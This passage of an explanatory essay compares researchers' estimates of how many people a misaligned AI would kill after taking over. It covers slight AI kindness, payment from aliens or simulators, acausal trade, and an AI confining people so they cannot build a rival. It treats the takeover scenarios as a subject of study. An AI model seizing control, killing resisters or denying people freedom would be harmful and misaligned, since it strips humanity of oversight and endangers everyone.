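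Messiness matters because each extra preference is another possible reason for an AI to keep people alive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has 200 separate preferences and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of giving it such a reason. The chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance, the total is 2 per cent. Christiano and Soares could agree that an AI's preferences will be messy and still disagree about whether it will care, because nobody knows whether 1 per cent or 1 in 10,000 is closer to the truth.

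The only highly intelligent minds we can examine are human, and people spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on odd causes. Christiano thinks we would collectively give more than a millionth of our resources to protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. He finds it strange to be confident that AI will be a million times less kind than that. Competition would hardly affect such kindness, since it takes so few resources.

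Yudkowsky argues that human kindness comes from our peculiar history. Our ancestors lived in small groups, traded favours, and understood other people partly by imagining themselves in their place. AI has a different history, so he expects it not to be kind. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes kindness look less like an accident, because other minds could become kind through some of those causes or through different ones. Developers also train AI to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward it for treating users well.

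Christiano found one counterargument more compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness when our ancestors were not very clever, and has had little time to remove it since. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so training could remove its kindness. He thought this would happen only if kindness was a disadvantage during training. It might be a disadvantage for an AI rewarded for beating competitors, but a customer-service AI would probably do better by being kind.

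Our treatment of animals is less reassuring than Christiano's figure suggests. People spend money to protect cows from cruelty, but they also kill hundreds of millions of cows a year because they like beef. A weak preference decides what happens only when no stronger preference conflicts with it. Slight care alone would save people only if the AI wanted nothing from them that it valued more than their lives. That is plausible if people are useful to it only as raw material, but not if it needs test subjects.

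Soares and Christiano also disagreed about whether an AI that cared slightly about people would treat them in ways they could accept. Soares thought humans who met less developed aliens would be tempted to improve them, perhaps by teaching them the meaning of friendship, instead of giving them what they wanted. Christiano replied that most people would stop if the aliens plainly hated the help, and that only some utilitarians would carry on.

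This exchange made Soares think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them. In the comments on his essay, he had already called it "moderately likely" that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he does not count replacing people with an improved imitation as survival. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the AI would have to care about and partly about what counts as survival.

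### Could somebody else pay for our survival?

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if it expected a reward from someone who did care about them. Writers on the subject have suggested three ways this could happen, and none requires people to have anything to offer.

The most straightforward reason is trade with aliens. As the AI spreads through space, it may eventually meet other civilisations, and some may be willing to pay for living humans. An AI that foresees this before it ruins the Earth has a reason to keep people alive. This could hold even if the average alien doesn't care about us. If the AI expected to meet 10,000 civilisations and one in 1,000 would pay, it would have ten buyers. A comment under *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that sparing people might also show other superintelligences that the AI was safe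 to deal with.

Soares agrees that an AI might sell people to aliens, but he expects it to sell stored records, as in the story he and Yudkowsky tell, so it could kill everybody first. Aliens would save people's lives only if they wanted the original living people and would pay more for them than for scans. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research adds that general benevolence would not be enough, because the aliens would have to mind the loss of humanity in particular so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for it.

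The second way depends on the AI doubting whether its world is real. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, defends a version of this argument and traces the idea to a message-board post by Rolf Nelson in 2007. It works like this:

1. Some civilisations, human or alien, keep control of their AI and become enormously rich.
2. They run simulations in which a young AI has just taken over its planet. The simulated AI can't tell that its world is a simulation.
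3. If it spares its people, the simulators use some of their real resources to further its goal, for example by making real paperclips. If it kills them, it gets nothing.
4. An AI that has taken over a real planet can't tell whether it is in a simulation either, so it spares people in case it is.

Suppose that out of 100 civilisations, 50 lose control of their AI, and each of the other 50 runs two simulations of a takeover. There are then 100 simulated takeovers and 50 real ones, so an AI that has just taken over should think there is a two-thirds chance that it is in a simulation. The argument could work even if the AI thought this was far less likely. If sparing people took a billionth of its resources, and it saw only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it was in a simulation, it would still gain on average by sparing them if the reward for doing so in a simulation was worth more than about a millionth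 of everything it could gain in the real world.

Soares objects that somebody has to provide the reward. A rich civilisation would have countless other uses for its resources, and he sees no reason why it would spend them on us. He also thinks that if humanity fails to control its AI, the failure will probably have been likely all along, so few civilisations like ours will have succeeded. Those few would have to divide their resources among many AIs. If one civilisation in 1,000 succeeded and set aside a millionth of its resources, it could offer about a billionth to each of the 999 AIs that took over elsewhere. That is roughly the most that preserving the Earth would take, so the offer might just be enough for people to survive. If only one in a million succeeded, the offer would be far too small to save the Earth.

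An AI also can't be sure what any simulators want. They might be testing how efficiently it conquers a planet, in which case sparing people would lose it the reward. It seems likelier that a civilisation would reward mercy than murder, since most evolved creatures presumably want to survive. But an AI might give the idea little weight, or find a way to tell simulations from reality. If it cared only about paperclips in its own world, real or not, it wouldn't want the reward.

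The third way is cooperation with agents so far away that no signal can ever pass between them. Suppose two copies of the same AI are in separate rooms, and each can give up one paperclip so that the other gets ten. They can't communicate, but they reason identically, so each knows the other will make the same choice. Each therefore has a reason to give. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many agents that reason like the AI but want different things. If the AI helps with their goals, that is evidence that they are helping with its own. If some of them want creatures like us to survive, sparing people would be an easy way for the AI to help them. Philosophers call this *acausal trade* or, in one version, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

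Christiano thinks such reasoning would be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares says the evidential version has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. An AI might reasonably doubt that its choices reveal anything about agents that developed around another star and care about other things. Even if its choices do, those agents might prefer help with something other than our survival.

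Soares's broader complaint is that in all these cases people would already have lost nearly everything and would be relying on strangers to be both competent and kind, rather than trading with the AI. Another commenter on his essay called this a way of giving up. These are good reasons not to plan around such rescues, but they do not make rescue less likely. Greenblatt replies that even if almost everyone has better uses for their resources, a tiny fraction of possible rescuers could be enough. He also warns that, by the same reasoning, somebody might reward an AI for threatening people as a way to pressure those who care about them.

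### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt quantified these considerations in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research. He assumed that misaligned AI had already taken over, so his figures don't measure how likely a takeover is.

He started with deaths from industrial expansion. He guessed an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, counting both its own preferences and rewards from others. He gave a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AI might be impatient, locked in competition, or bad at acting on tiny preferences. Together, these guesses give a 68 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough.

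He then allowed for a 30 per cent chance that the AI has a much stronger motive, to which it would devote more than a thousandth of its resources, and which would usually overcome those obstacles. This lowered the chance of failure from 20 per cent to about 15 per cent and raised the chance that people survive the expansion to about 72 per cent. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. His final estimate was a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

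| Cause of death | Chance that everyone dies | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Kills about 30% of people on average |
| AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | Kills about 25% of people on average |

The figures in the last row apply if expansion does not kill everyone. They cover deaths from fighting, from failed takeover attempts by other AIs, and from killings that help the AI keep power afterwards. Greenblatt thinks a takeover might kill almost nobody or most of humanity, and that a weaker AI would be more likely to kill many people.

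The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, or 22 to 23 per cent after allowing for overlap. Greenblatt's figure of "about 25 per cent" is fair because the inputs are so rough. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about 50 per cent of people.

He doesn't show how he got the 35 per cent, but his other guesses roughly support it. They imply that, if anyone survives, expansion kills an average of about 16 per cent of people and the takeover about 21 per cent. The AI's own wish to kill or change people might add another 3 per cent. If these causes are independent, together they kill about 36 per cent of people.

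The 50 per cent average combines cases in which everyone dies with cases in which hardly anyone does, so it does not mean that half of humanity is likely to die. He also counts unwanted uploads as deaths, so some of the dead might have copies running on a computer.

Greenblatt's 85 per cent figure matters most but has the least support. He lists the possible motives but says he ran out of time to discuss them in detail. The reader who doubted that aliens would care about us put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Most of that came from the possibility of dealing with aliens, and only about one percentage point came from preferences the AI had picked up in training. Since Greenblatt expects an AI with no such motive to kill everyone, replacing his figure with the reader's would raise the chance of extinction to at least 85 per cent.

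Raising the 85 per cent estimate would change the expected death toll less than lowering it would. Even if every AI cared slightly about people, it might still kill them to win a war, because it would care more about avoiding a real chance of losing. On Greenblatt's figures, the takeover alone would still kill about a quarter of humanity on average.

His estimates have also changed. In an earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover. He lowered this to about a third when another commenter asked him to explain it, and later to about 20 per cent. He deserves credit for changing his mind openly, but the changes are as large as many of the disagreements between researchers.

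### Why other estimates are higher

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin gave a much higher estimate of expected deaths given a takeover, about 89 per cent of people. He expects an AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. His main reason is that people would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He also expects defences such as hospitals, power grids and armies to keep deaths down until they collapse all at once, after which deaths would rise very quickly.

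Levin compares this to plane crashes. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because a crash violent enough to kill half the passengers usually kills the rest. The comparison is weak, because the passengers are all in one place and hit the ground together. Wars, famines and plagues are closer to what he describes, and they usually leave survivors. The Black Death killed perhaps half of Europe's population. But none of those disasters involved a superintelligence trying to kill the survivors.

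His argument about resistance is better, but it assumes that people could still threaten the AI when the oceans began to heat up. An AI that had already taken away their weapons, chip factories and power stations could ignore their resistance, so it would have little need to kill them. Even if it cared about people only slightly, it might build them shelters.

The 89 per cent also depends on what counts as a takeover. Without assuming one, Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that AI kills everyone or keeps only a tiny fraction of people in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. Suppose that half of humanity dies in the middle group, and that the first two groups are all takeovers and the last group includes none. Expected deaths given a takeover are then (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89 per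 cent of people, which matches his figure. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were instead takeovers that killed almost nobody, expected deaths given a takeover would fall to about 70 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it overwhelmingly likely that everyone would die, but they don't give a probability. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say the title isn't meant to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might just manage to save the friend.

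| | Greenblatt | Levin | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the AI have a slight reason to spare people? | Probably (85%) | Perhaps, but it may act irrationally | Very unlikely in a form that helps |
| How deadly is the takeover? | Could kill almost nobody or most people | Usually kills very few or nearly everyone | AI wins easily and leaves no survivors |
| Chance that everyone dies | About 25% | Up to 78%, including "zoo" cases | Overwhelmingly likely |
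| Expected deaths | About 50% | About 89% | Nearly everyone |

Greenblatt and Levin disagree mainly about what happens when people resist and how rational the AI would be. Levin points out that today's models often misbehave by slipping into a deluded or malicious persona, and he thinks a superintelligence might do something similar. An AI in that state might kill people even if it lost a great deal. Greenblatt disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether an AI is likely to care slightly about people and whether that care would take a form that kept them alive.

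More evidence about current models could narrow the second disagreement a little. Christiano's view would look better if models kept a weak concern for people through heavy training for other goals, and Soares's view would look better if that concern disappeared whenever it conflicted with those goals. Neither result would show what a superintelligence would do after years of redesigning itself. It is hard to think of any experiment that would help with the question of rewards from aliens or simulators.

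### What slight care would buy

An AI that gave people only a billionth of its resources could still make them rich. A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Split among 8 billion people, it comes to nearly 50 megawatts each, about 20,000 times the power the average person uses now. But an AI that only wanted people to survive would have no reason to give them that much, because a shelter or a computer full of uploads would be enough.

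The AI would also have a reason to deny people freedom, because free people might build a rival. Suppose that leaving people free carried a one in a million chance of losing the AI a hundredth of everything it had. The expected loss would be one part in a hundred million, ten times the billionth that the AI was willing to give up for them. It would therefore let them live but keep them away from advanced computers and spacecraft. The superintelligent guards that a commenter on Soares's essay proposed might remove most of the risk without such limits, but people would still live under guard.

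Even if the guards never interfered, the AI would decide what happened to nearly all of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a tragedy for humanity to end up in a "terrarium" when it could have filled the stars with life, though they doubt people would get even that. Christiano also cares whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, not only whether people survive. People could not demand a larger share, because they would have nothing to bargain with and their survival would depend on the AI's preferences.

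People disagree about how bad this would be. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers for the mildest outcome they would still call doom if somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly anything a person can. The options included an AI that keeps 1,000 people on a space station forever and one that takes control without bloodshed, stops people from settling space and makes them much better off. About 80 per cent of the 21 people who answered did not count losing control as doom in itself. Among the 12 who estimated the chance that AGI would cause mass loss of life, the median estimate was 15 per cent. These samples are far too small to generalise from.

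A larger survey from February 2026 asked 59 people who work on AI safety and other existential risks to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25 per cent. This can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 25 per cent, because the survey question doesn't assume a takeover and combines extinction with disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

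Greenblatt doesn't think the dispute over how many people would die should change what anyone does, since a takeover would be disastrous even if everyone survived. That is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about the long-run future. But a commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The difference between a 25 per cent and a 95 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover matters a great deal to them, and a researcher who tells them that everyone would almost certainly die should have good evidence.
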